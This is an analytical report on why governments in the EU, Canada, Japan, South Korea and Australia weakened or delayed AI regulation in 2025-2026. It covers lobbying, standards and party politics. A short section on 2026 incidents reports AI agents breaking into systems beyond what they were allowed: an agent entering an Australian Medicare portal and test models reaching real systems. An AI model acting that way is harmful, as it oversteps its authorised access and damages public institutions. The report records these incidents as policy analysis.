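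| High-risk systems in products | August 2027 | August 2029 | August 2028 | 12 months |

They therefore got two thirds of the delay they wanted for stand-alone systems, half for products and none for general-purpose models.

The delay helps companies more than its length suggests, because some systems will never have to comply. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the system has to comply only if the company later changes its design significantly. Sellers of hiring software, for instance, now have 16 more months to release products that this exemption covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

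The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal, so a pause would have meant suspending rules in force. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) found no material changes to these duties. The EU also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them. The office will be the main supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group.

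Companies got much less than they wanted on another request, about the duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted a one-year grace period for systems already on the market. The Commission proposed six months. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text, gives these systems four months.

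The Parliament and the governments also used the omnibus to ban "nudifier" apps, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and extends to general image generators if such misuse is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. It followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Legislators acted quickly on a harm that had just been in the news while postponing rules against less visible ones.

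### What the lobbying figures measure

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these figures from the EU's Transparency Register, in which organisations report their own lobbying costs.

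The two groups also counted 146 meetings between large technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025, and 232 with members of the Parliament, according to Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025). That is about three meetings per working day. AI was the most common subject of lobbying, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

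The €151 million spending total is easily misread, as in Marinescu's headline, because it covers the whole digital industry's lobbying on all subjects, including privacy, online platforms and telecoms. The ten biggest spenders, which include Spain's Telefónica and South Korea's Samsung, accounted for €49 million of it. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025.

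*From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), by Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, gives a newer figure of €73 million for the technology sector. This figure includes only companies that spend over €1 million a year, so it does not mean that spending fell by half.

These figures are good evidence that the industry cared about the outcome and had ample access to officials, but not that it got its way. Spending also rose between 2021 and 2023, when the EU passed the DMA and the DSA and negotiated the AI Act.

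### Comparing requests with the proposal

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) looks for influence more directly, by comparing each change in the November proposals with similar requests from companies and their associations. Many of the requests came from submissions to the Commission's consultation that autumn. Most of the changes concern privacy law, but the groups also found close matches on the AI Act.

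| Subject | Company request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after standards or guidance (CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE) | 6 or 12 months after, with final deadlines | Fixed dates |
| Registering systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration (Dot Europe, DIGITALEUROPE) | No registration | Simplified registration |
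| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Allowed for all AI systems and models | Allowed for all, but only where strictly necessary |

As with Aleph Alpha and the German government in 2023, a match between what a company requested and what officials did does not by itself prove influence. The match is stronger evidence if the company asked first and few others supported the idea, and stronger still if the request was so specific that officials would probably not have thought of it themselves.

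The delay itself does badly on this test because many others also wanted it. EU leaders called for simpler rules in March, June and October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, reports support outside big business as well. SMEunited, which represents small companies, wanted the start of the duties to depend on standards, and so did the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body that includes trade unions.

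The registration requirement is a more telling case. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive area such as hiring, if the system performs only a narrow task. The provider must then register the system in a public database. Dot Europe, an association of online companies, asked the Commission to drop this requirement, and the Commission proposed to do so. Europe's data protection authorities and consumer groups objected. Given so much opposition from outside business, company lobbying is a likely reason for the proposal, although the Commission was looking for paperwork to cut and could have picked this requirement on its own.

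The governments and the Parliament then restored registration in a simpler form, so the companies lost most of what they had gained. Because the campaign groups published their comparison in January 2026, before this change, it measures influence on the Commission's draft, not on the law.

The method is also biased towards finding influence. The two groups looked for requests that resembled the proposals but did not count those the Commission ignored. Meta, for example, had asked for a pause in implementing and enforcing the AI Act, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish the databases of AI systems. Including all such failures would show a lower success rate.

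### American technology companies and European manufacturers

Corporate Europe Observatory treats DIGITALEUROPE as a voice of the large American companies, all of which are members. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied that these companies are a small part of its membership of 43 national associations and 120 companies, and that each member has one vote. A company with a large Brussels office can still have more influence than other members, because it can do more of the drafting. But the group's 2026 demands partly support its reply, since several concerned machinery, radio equipment and medical devices, which matter much more to European manufacturers than to Meta.

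Siemens and SAP wanted more than a delay to Europe's AI rules. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that their chief executives called for a revision in July 2025. Roland Busch of Siemens had refused to sign a letter asking for a postponement because it did not go far enough. Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) lists Siemens among the companies behind the July letter, but the signatory was the head of Siemens Energy, a separate company.

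Manufacturers objected mainly to complying with two laws for one product. A maker of industrial robots already has to satisfy the EU's machinery law, and the AI Act would have added its own requirements and checks. Industry groups wanted the EU to put its AI requirements into existing product laws. The Commission did not propose this for machinery in November 2025, but a month later it suggested something similar for medical devices.

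This disagreement held up the deal in April 2026. Just before negotiators met again, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an open letter warning of deindustrialisation, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The agreement of 7 May exempted machinery from most of the AI Act, but not medical devices or toys. The Commission must now add comparable AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

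The machinery exemption is the best evidence that industry changed the final law. Manufacturers had specifically asked for it, the Commission had not included it in its proposal, and delays to the standards alone did not make it necessary. But the idea cannot have come from the open letter, because the Parliament's committees had already voted in March to reduce the burden on AI in regulated products. Germany also has Europe's largest machinery industry, so its government had reason to favour the exemption whether or not Siemens asked for it.

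The largest permanent exemption went to a sector in which Europe is strong, rather than to general-purpose models or content marking, where American technology companies had most to gain. This suggests that the delay was not mainly a victory for those companies.

### The missing standards

The simplest rival explanation is that companies could not comply on time. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, but does not give a figure or a test for each kind of system. European standards organisations write technical standards that are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but this is harder, especially for small ones.

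In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE expected only a few of the standards to be ready by mid-2026, and several others no earlier than late 2026 or 2027. The Act had given governments until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, but only a few had done so.

A lobby group has an interest in stressing such problems, but others also identified them. Niestadt's briefing describes the same delays and reports that Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the later dates reasonable. In the omnibus, the Parliament and the governments gave delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities as their reasons for the postponement.

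The missing standards also explain which duties the EU delayed. The executives had asked for a pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU delayed only the high-risk duties, which depended on the standards. Developers of general-purpose models could follow the code of practice instead.

But the standards do not explain why the Commission also proposed in the omnibus to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI well enough to use it. It estimated that ending this duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum €429.5 million it expected from all the changes to the Act. It expected starting the high-risk duties later to save between €68 million and €204 million. The final law restored a weaker duty to support staff training, so businesses will probably save less on training than the Commission estimated.

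Late standards did not determine the length of the delay. The Commission had several options, including proposing a shorter delay or letting the duties start on time with an initial period free of fines, as South Korea did. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that its changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

Small companies seem to have wanted something different from large ones. In the Commission's consultation, several business representatives asked for a new timetable for the high-risk duties, while small companies asked more for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance than for changes to the law. The small companies' position fits the standards explanation well, but it also suggests that the Commission was listening to larger companies when it reopened the Act.

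### Small states, Germany and the new Parliament

Šitera and Eberle (2026), in *Deregulatory avant-garde?*, trace the omnibus to smaller EU members that had disliked strict digital rules for about a decade. These countries, mostly Nordic, Baltic, Benelux and Central European, belong to the D9+, a group that took shape in the mid-2010s during the GDPR negotiations. Its members saw themselves as small, open economies that could neither match Germany's capacity to regulate nor afford French-style support for national industries. In 2020 they asked for voluntary rules on AI instead of binding ones.

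While the EU was expanding its digital rules, these governments could only try to soften them. Czechia, for example, worked quietly to exempt small and medium-sized companies. When the Commission began talking about simplification in 2025, these governments could argue openly for fewer rules. Šitera and Eberle call the omnibus a "tipping point" rather than a turning point because the governments that pushed for it had not changed their minds.

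The timing supports this explanation, because the D9+ wanted light AI rules before ChatGPT was released, Mistral was founded or Trump's second term began. The explanation also helps to explain why the Commission found so much support among governments. Šitera and Eberle name Sweden, Finland and Czechia as the most eager.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They point out that the commissioners who presented the omnibus came from small countries, but commissioners present the laws that fall under their portfolios and are supposed to act independently of their home governments. One of the three, Valdis Dombrovskis, is from Latvia, not Estonia as they write.

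The small states also lacked the votes to pass the omnibus by themselves, since an EU law normally needs the support of governments representing at least 65 percent of the population. Germany's support was therefore valuable. Friedrich Merz's government replaced Olaf Scholz's in May 2025, and Šitera and Eberle think the change was enough to return Germany to its "free-market instincts". In 2023, under Scholz, Germany wanted lighter rules for models but still argued for regulating the uses of AI. By the end of 2025 it supported delaying the rules on uses as well.

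Technology companies lobbied the new German government too. In August 2025 Google sent it a paper on the GDPR, asking among other things for permission to refuse people's requests about their personal data when answering would take disproportionate effort. Germany then pressed the Commission to limit such requests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see Google's influence here, but the limit the Commission proposed depends on whether people abuse the right to make requests, not on the effort of answering them. The example shows that Google had access to the German government, but because it concerns privacy law, it doesn't show that Germany's position on the AI Act came from Google.

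After the European elections of June 2024, the centre-right European People's Party could now form a majority in the Parliament with parties further to the right, without its usual socialist and liberal partners. Lobbyists noticed, and Meta met members of far-right and hard-right groups 38 times between the elections and January 2026, compared with once in the whole previous term. These 38 meetings often covered the omnibus.

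The final vote figures give little support to the idea that a new right-wing majority passed the AI omnibus (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
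| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Three groups to the right of the People's Party | 33 | 6 | 135 |
| The Left and members without a group | 17 | 45 | 7 |
| Total | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The three groups further to the right supplied only 8 percent of the votes in favour, and most of their members abstained. The centre-right, socialists and liberals had more than enough votes without them. The threat of a right-wing majority may still have made the socialists more willing to compromise, but there is no way to tell from the final vote. Meta may also have been more interested in the separate privacy proposals, which the Parliament had not yet settled.

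Voting by country fits the D9+ explanation better. Nineteen of the 21 Swedish members and 17 of the 19 Czech members who took part voted in favour of the delay, compared with 7 of the 73 members from France, which had led the opposition to the AI Act in 2023. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that most of the French members abstained, including many liberals and socialists. Party membership explains some of these differences, and members of the Parliament do not vote on behalf of their governments.

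### How much lobbying added

In their letter, the executives asked for the same two-year pause on two sets of duties. The request failed for general-purpose models, which soon had a workable code of practice, and partly succeeded for high-risk systems, which had no standards. This suggests that lobbying alone was not enough to win a delay. The comparison is imperfect because the model duties were due within a month of the letter, and the EU could hardly have amended the Act by then. But the Commission could still have proposed in November to suspend them, and it did not.

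Without the lobbying, the EU would probably still have postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had said in June 2025 that late tools could justify a pause. The tools were late, and large majorities of governments and members of the Parliament agreed to a pause. But the delay might have been shorter, and the Commission might have proposed it without other changes. In early 2026 even DIGITALEUROPE wanted a separate law for the delay, so that legislators would have time for the larger changes. The Commission had combined the two, which put the whole package under a deadline. Anyone who opposed part of it risked letting the high-risk duties start without standards.

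Companies had the most influence over details that the public rarely noticed, such as the registration proposal and the treatment of machinery. They could also supply legal wording and examples to officials who had already decided to simplify the Act. Such help is valuable to a Commission in a hurry, and it can alter the content of a law even if it doesn't affect anyone's view on whether to delay it.

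The new dates will make it easier to test whether missing standards explain the delay. In the omnibus, the Parliament and the governments told the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. If they are ready before December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, missing standards will no longer be a convincing reason.

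## Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, 2025

In Britain and the EU, several possible causes of the shift appeared at almost the same time. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia differed more from one another. Trump threatened Canada directly and repeatedly. Australia changed course with little sign of American pressure and no AI company to protect. Japan had preferred voluntary rules for years. South Korea brought a binding law into force just as other governments were dropping theirs.

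### Canada

Canada's AI bill had stalled months before Trump won the election. It was part of a larger bill, C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. A parliamentary committee held 31 meetings on C-27 and heard 69 witnesses, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*. The committee began its clause-by-clause review in April 2024, stopped at the end of May, and said in November that it would not resume until at least February 2025. By then it had considered only 11 amendments from a long list, and the parties still disagreed about the AI rules and a proposed privacy tribunal.

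In January 2025 Justin Trudeau, who was about to step down as prime minister, had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and Canada's AI bill lapsed. The bill failed because of slow progress and a leadership crisis, not because of any decision to abandon AI regulation.

Canada's new government took about a year to drop the idea of AI-specific regulation. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as AI minister. In his first speech as minister, on 10 June, Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and towards wider use of Canadian AI, according to *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* (Hemmadi, 2025). Two weeks later he told The Logic (2025) that the proposed AI law in Bill C-27 would not return wholesale, but that he might revive parts of it. By December he planned to bring back only the bill's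 privacy half, according to *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (paNOW, 2025). *AI for All, Details to Follow* (Geist, 2026) notes that the national AI strategy of June 2026 included no plans for AI-specific regulation and relied on privacy and online safety laws.

One of Solomon's two main reasons was that the United States and China did not want to accept any constraint, so Canada would be regulating alone. The other was economic. In BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, he warned of a "terrible productivity loss" if laws held back innovation, and claimed that adopting AI could raise Canada's GDP by up to 8 percent. BetaKit contrasted this with a study of 7,000 workplaces that found limited productivity gains from chatbots. Carney had already told his ministers to raise productivity by "deploying AI at scale".

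Canada's government already wanted to promote AI before Carney took office. Trudeau's 2024 budget had set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. Carney's first budget included C$925.6 million for AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money already allocated. The two governments differed mainly over whether to regulate AI while funding it.

Canada did give in to Trump on another technology policy. In late June 2025 he broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, which would have taken 3 percent of large technology companies' Canadian revenue above C$20 million. Canada dropped the tax within days, just before payments were due, according to the BBC's *Canada drops tech tax to restart US trade talks*. Britain has kept a similar tax, so tariff threats seem to have worked better on Canada, as expected given its dependence on American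 trade.

There is much less evidence that threats changed Canada's AI rules. Solomon gave his speech more than two weeks before Trump broke off the talks, and the AI bill had lapsed months earlier. *Digital Trade Alignment* (Geist, August 2026) lists the Canadian policies that a trade deal with the United States might affect. The list includes the tax, payments by streaming services, payments for news links and rules on where companies store data, but not a general AI law. Geist also observes that Washington tends to object to laws in force, not to bills before Parliament.

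The United States probably influenced Canada mainly through Solomon's argument about acting alone. Paul Samson, who heads a Canadian think tank on international governance, told paNOW that Canada was "a little bit shy" about leading on AI because of Trump and the American technology companies. But in September 2026, after American officials and AI executives had urged other countries to keep new regulation to a minimum, Solomon said that Canada would protect its people "on our own terms" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*). By then his government had a bill on chatbot companies before Parliament.

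Canada also had a national champion in Cohere. Solomon wanted to use the government's industrial policy to "champion our champions" and named Cohere as an example (The Canadian Press, 2025). But the previous government had committed up to C$240 million to a data centre for Cohere while still trying to pass the AI bill, so support for the company was compatible with regulation.

Business had far more access to officials than other groups. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, found that Trudeau's government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups about C-27, compared with 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups. Large technology companies complained that the AI rules were out of step with other major markets, and Solomon later made a similar argument. But Trudeau's ministers had not dropped the bill despite this access, and not every AI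 company wanted it dropped. Mike Murchison, the head of Ada, another start-up that Solomon had praised, thought the government should reintroduce C-27 with added measures to widen access to AI.

### Japan

In May 2025 Japan passed its first law on AI, which mainly directs the government to promote the technology. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. It also allows officials to collect information from companies about good practice and serious incidents. Under the law, companies should try to use AI to become more efficient, but they face no penalties for not complying. The science and technology minister's stated goal was to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country", according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

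Whether this was a shift depends on the starting date. In 2021 Japan's economy ministry called binding rules for AI in general "unnecessary at the moment", and the government relied on guidelines and existing laws for each industry. In *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the law firm White & Case described the new law as "not a major shift".

For about a year, Japan seemed likely to regulate the most powerful models. In February 2024, a member of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI team published a draft law on frontier AI developers, according to Atsumi & Sakai (2024). The party's preliminary rules would include penalties for developers such as OpenAI, Reuters reported (*Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*). In May, a government white paper also recommended rules for large models.

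Japan's commitment to an AI law was limited even in 2024. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said in August that any law would be friendly to business, and that discussion of whether Japan needed one had "just started", according to Japan Up Close's *What Potential New Regulations Mean for Japan's AI Strategy* (2024). His party was already using the slogan about the most AI-friendly country in April, more than six months before Trump's election.

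Japan's government dropped the idea of special rules for large models in an expert report published on 4 February 2025. In CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), Habuka, a former economy ministry official, called the 2024 proposals an exception to a policy that had changed little since about 2016. He thought plans in the EU, the United States and other allied countries had probably influenced the proposals. Habuka has reasons to stress continuity, because he helped design the older policy and represents an association of nearly 100 companies. But the ministry's 2021 position supports his account, as does a 2023 ruling party paper, which warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if its rules differed too much from those abroad.

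That concern gave Japan a reason to pass an AI law while the United States and Europe were planning theirs, and then a reason to wait as they became more doubtful. Japan therefore moved towards regulation and back again within about a year.

Habuka attributed the return to lighter rules to several causes. Experts still found it hard to assess the safety of advanced models, other governments were losing interest in regulation, and the Liberal Democratic Party had lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. The DeepSeek shock did not cause the change. Habuka points out in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that the government had released the expert report for public comment before the shock, and by then it had also rejected rules aimed only at large models. The EU's Competitiveness Compass and the Paris summit,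 which he also mentions, came after the draft, so they did not cause the change either. Trump revoked Biden's AI order only a week before the shock, but he had promised to do so during his campaign, and Japanese officials could have taken that into account.

The election result is the most convincing explanation of the timing, because the economic reasons for light rules were older. In 2023 private investment in Japanese AI was $680 million, about 1 percent of the American figure and a sixth of the British one, even though Japan's economy is larger than Britain's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a direct response to low investment and adoption. The government also hopes AI can replace some of the labour Japan is losing as its workforce shrinks.

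According to Habuka, the expert report also warned that Japanese companies were so careful to obey rules that a new AI law might discourage them from using AI at all. If they follow guidance as carefully, voluntary rules may achieve more in Japan than elsewhere. But the government no longer seems content to rely on them. In November 2026 one of its panels outlined a bill to add penalties to Japan's AI law, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

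### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after Trump's election, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires human oversight of AI in areas such as healthcare and nuclear safety, and it requires companies to label products that use generative AI. The government kept these duties but suspended the fines for breaking them.

In August 2025, South Korean officials were leaning towards suspending some or all of the AI law's duties and penalties for a few years to ease business concerns (Yoo 2025, *Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact*). In September they decided to start the duties on time and delay only the fines. A draft decree in November kept this plan despite requests from industry (Yoo 2025, *South Korea unveils draft AI decree, plans to suspend fines*). In December the science ministry again rejected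 calls to suspend the duties. When the law took effect, the government promised at least a year without fines or fact-finding investigations, and a support desk to help companies comply (Yoo 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

The delay weakened the law more than these refusals suggest. IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period's intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Without investigations, the government will struggle to know who is complying, and a company that breaks the rules has little to fear in the first year. Still, companies have legal duties now, and the government can begin to enforce them without another law. The EU's equivalent duties on high-risk systems have not yet started.

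The government's aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers helps to explain its leniency, but it was also a reason to pass a law. The government hoped the Act would help make the country a leader in AI, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). *The Korea Herald* described the Act as an attempt to shape global norms by moving first (Jie 2026, *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*). Because this aim can justify both strict and lenient rules, it cannot explain why the government chose this particular mixture.

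Business complaints explain the mixture better, because companies asked for a suspension and got part of one. There is less evidence that the government was protecting Naver, LG or any other developer of large models. Start-ups were among the companies that complained in January 2026, and they objected to vague wording and the burden of compliance. These are problems for small companies with few lawyers, whether or not they build their own models. South Korea's large developers may have lobbied privately, but the government did not exempt them from the duties.

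Concern about the social risks of AI also gave the law support at home. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* links the law to such risks, including the use of AI to make sexually explicit content, mostly of underage girls. If ministers had suspended the whole law, they would have had to explain why they were delaying it after such abuse.

American trade complaints seem to have had little effect on the duties. South Korea exports a great deal to the United States and depends on it for defence, but the government kept the duties despite the risk of trade tensions, which MLex noted in September 2025. Some American companies also face a duty that their Korean competitors do not. According to the US International Trade Administration, a foreign company may have to appoint a representative in South Korea if, for example, it has at least a million daily users there. Suspending fines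 helps American companies as much as Korean ones, so the US government's wishes may have contributed to that decision, but the Korean companies' requests are enough to explain it.

### Australia

Australia kept its plans for regulation longer than Canada or Japan did. The government had proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings in September 2024. In August 2025, more than six months after Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1, it was still preparing to regulate, possibly through a separate AI law, according to Information Age. On 2 December it published a National AI Plan that dropped the guardrails. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this "a major reversal". The government argued that existing laws were sufficient and that it could deal with particular harms through small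 changes. It also planned to set up an AI safety institute.

The most important development between August and December was probably a report from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body. In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the commission recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails, look for gaps in existing law and introduce AI-specific regulation only as "a last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and raise labour productivity by 4.3 percent.

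A gain of 4.3 percent over the decade is about 0.4 percent a year. That would be useful for a country worried about productivity, but it is much smaller than the 1.5 percent a year that the British government used to promote its growth plan. Both figures measure the benefits of AI, not the cost of regulating it.

The commission published the report ahead of a meeting on economic reform that Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, was holding later that month, and Capital Brief expected the report's recommendations to inform the discussion. The government then did roughly what the commission had advised on guardrails. It gave reasons for its plan besides productivity, mentioning better health and disability services, secure jobs and a fairer country in a response to a Senate committee.

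Critics saw the Productivity Commission's advice as a product of lobbying. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) accused the commission of swallowing "the AI marketing hype" and said most Australians wanted the government to protect them. The accusation does not show that companies influenced the commission. Economists who generally prefer to fix existing laws before adding new ones could have reached the same conclusion on their own.

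There is slightly better evidence that companies and others influenced the plan. The government says on its consultation page that responses to the guardrails proposal helped shape the plan, according to IAPP. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the Business Council of Australia welcomed the result as a step towards a "once-in-a-generation economic opportunity", but this does not show that the council helped cause it.

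The commission had also suggested a new exemption that would let AI companies train their models on copyrighted works. The government ruled this out in October 2025, according to the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, although developers would have gained a great deal from it. Ministers were therefore willing to reject both the commission's advice and the interests of AI companies. Australian writers, musicians and publishers had an obvious financial reason to oppose the exemption. The guardrails protected a wider public from harms that mostly had not happened yet, so dropping them probably hurt the government less politically than granting the exemption would have.

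There is little sign that fear of Trump made Australia drop its proposed AI guardrails. Eight days after publishing its AI plan, the government began to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which mainly affected American companies. If it had wanted to avoid any dispute with Washington over technology, it would have had more reason to delay the ban than to drop unfinished AI proposals. It may still have dropped them to avoid a second dispute.

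The decision lasted less than a year, until ministers announced new binding rules after the Medicare breach of 2026.

### Comparing the four countries

In the table, a cause is "strong" if the timing fits and either ministers named it or their decision closely matched it. It is "weak" if the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "absent" if there is no good evidence that it contributed. The ratings cover AI rules, not spending on AI.

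| Explanation | Canada | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's return | Strong | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| DeepSeek shock | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Economic stagnation | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| National champions | Weak | Absent | Weak | Absent |
| Fading attention | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent |
| Industry lobbying | Weak | Absent | Strong | Weak |

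Trump's return is rated "strong" as a cause in Canada because of Solomon's argument about regulating alone. Tariff threats by themselves would be rated "weak". Fading attention is rated "weak" in Canada because Solomon thought earlier ministers had worried too much about warnings. It is also rated "weak" in Japan because interest in regulating powerful models rose after the warnings of 2023 and fell again within about a year. Neither fact shows that the public had become less worried.

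The DeepSeek shock was not a general cause of weaker AI rules. Japan had already chosen its approach to AI rules, Australia kept its plans for them for months afterwards, and South Korea responded mainly by spending money.

A national champion was neither necessary for a retreat, as Australia shows, nor enough to cause a full one, as South Korea shows.

Exposure to American pressure also seems a poor predictor of how far each ally retreated. Canada is exposed and did retreat, but South Korea is exposed too and kept a binding law, while Australia gave up its plan with no clear sign of pressure. Trump's return may have mattered much more in some countries than in others.

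Slow growth is the best-supported cause, with three "strong" marks. But Canada and Japan had struggled with growth or productivity for years, so slow growth does not explain why they acted when they did. Other events determined the timing, such as a change of prime minister in Canada and an election in Japan. In Australia, the Productivity Commission turned a general worry about productivity into a recommendation to stop work on the guardrails.

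Two influences outside the six explanations also fit the pattern. The first is that bills and proposals are easier to drop than laws. South Korea was the only one of the four countries that had already passed a binding AI law, and the only one that kept its planned rules. The second is party politics. The Canadian bill stalled in a divided committee, and Japan's ruling party lost its majority while it was still considering a law. In both countries, plans for regulation might have failed even if ministers had kept supporting them.

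Four cases are too few to determine how much each cause contributed. If each of the six causes is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and four countries can cover at most four of them, so several explanations will fit equally well. Some of the ratings are also debatable. South Korea is rated "weak" for stagnation because its government talked about becoming a leading AI power, not about escaping slow growth. Anyone who treats these as the same motive would rate it "strong" and conclude that stagnation was important in all four countries.

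The four decisions were not independent. Japanese officials watched what the United States and Europe were doing, and Solomon cited the American and Chinese positions as a reason not to act alone. If one government's retreat encouraged the next, the countries need not have shared a cause, because an early retreat in Washington or Brussels could have spread to countries where the original reasons for it were weak.

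## New AI incidents and a partial return to safety, 2026

In the second half of 2026, officials began paying attention to warnings about AI again, while most of the other suspected causes of the shift remained. Trump was still president, allied governments still wanted faster growth, and technology companies still had easy access to ministers. If governments had turned away from safety mainly because the warnings had faded, they should now have turned back, and several partly did. British ministers again spoke about AI much as their predecessors had at Bletchley, but they still refused to pass the testing law that Labour had promised in 2024.

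### Agents, cyberattacks and public attention

Some of the year's incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in June, but that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions similar attacks by American companies' agents on government bodies in the United States and Canada. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

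Other incidents were attacks by people who used AI. In late November a cyberattack forced services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had probably helped the attackers. He added that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The comparison is rough, because officials often have to infer AI's part in an attack, as they did here from its speed and nature, and they will find more cases once they start looking.

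The public noticed too. YouGov found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the top threats to humanity had more than doubled in a year. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office. Two days later his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack, as Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

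Officials had new evidence as well as new headlines. AISI told Burnham, in a letter published at his request on 30 November, that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models. AISI said this had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. A government that returned to regulation in the autumn may have been responding to the evidence or the headlines. A refusal to regulate is easier to interpret, because both favoured action and something else must have outweighed them.

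### What each explanation predicted

| Explanation | What should have followed the return of attention |
|---|---|
| Fading attention | Governments return to binding rules, most of all where attention rose most |
| Trump's return | Governments that depend on Washington hold back for as long as it opposes such rules |
| DeepSeek shock | Little change, since R1 was by then almost two years old |
| Economic stagnation | Governments add only rules that they can present as good for growth |
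| National champions | Countries with a frontier developer of their own resist, and others move first |
| Industry lobbying | Rules stay blocked while companies oppose them, and advance if companies change sides |

The predictions differ most over Britain. Attention rose sharply there, the country had no frontier developer of its own to protect, and in September OpenAI called for British legislation. Three of the six explanations therefore predicted a British bill on frontier models, or at least a firm promise of one, by the end of the year. Only the explanation based on American power clearly predicted no bill.

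### The King's Speech of May 2026

In 2025 the technology secretary postponed the AI bill until after the next King's Speech, which took place on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of which is an AI bill. The king did not mention AI. He announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to reduce unnecessary regulation, and Keir Starmer wrote in the document's introduction that "the immediate challenge is to keep removing barriers to growth".

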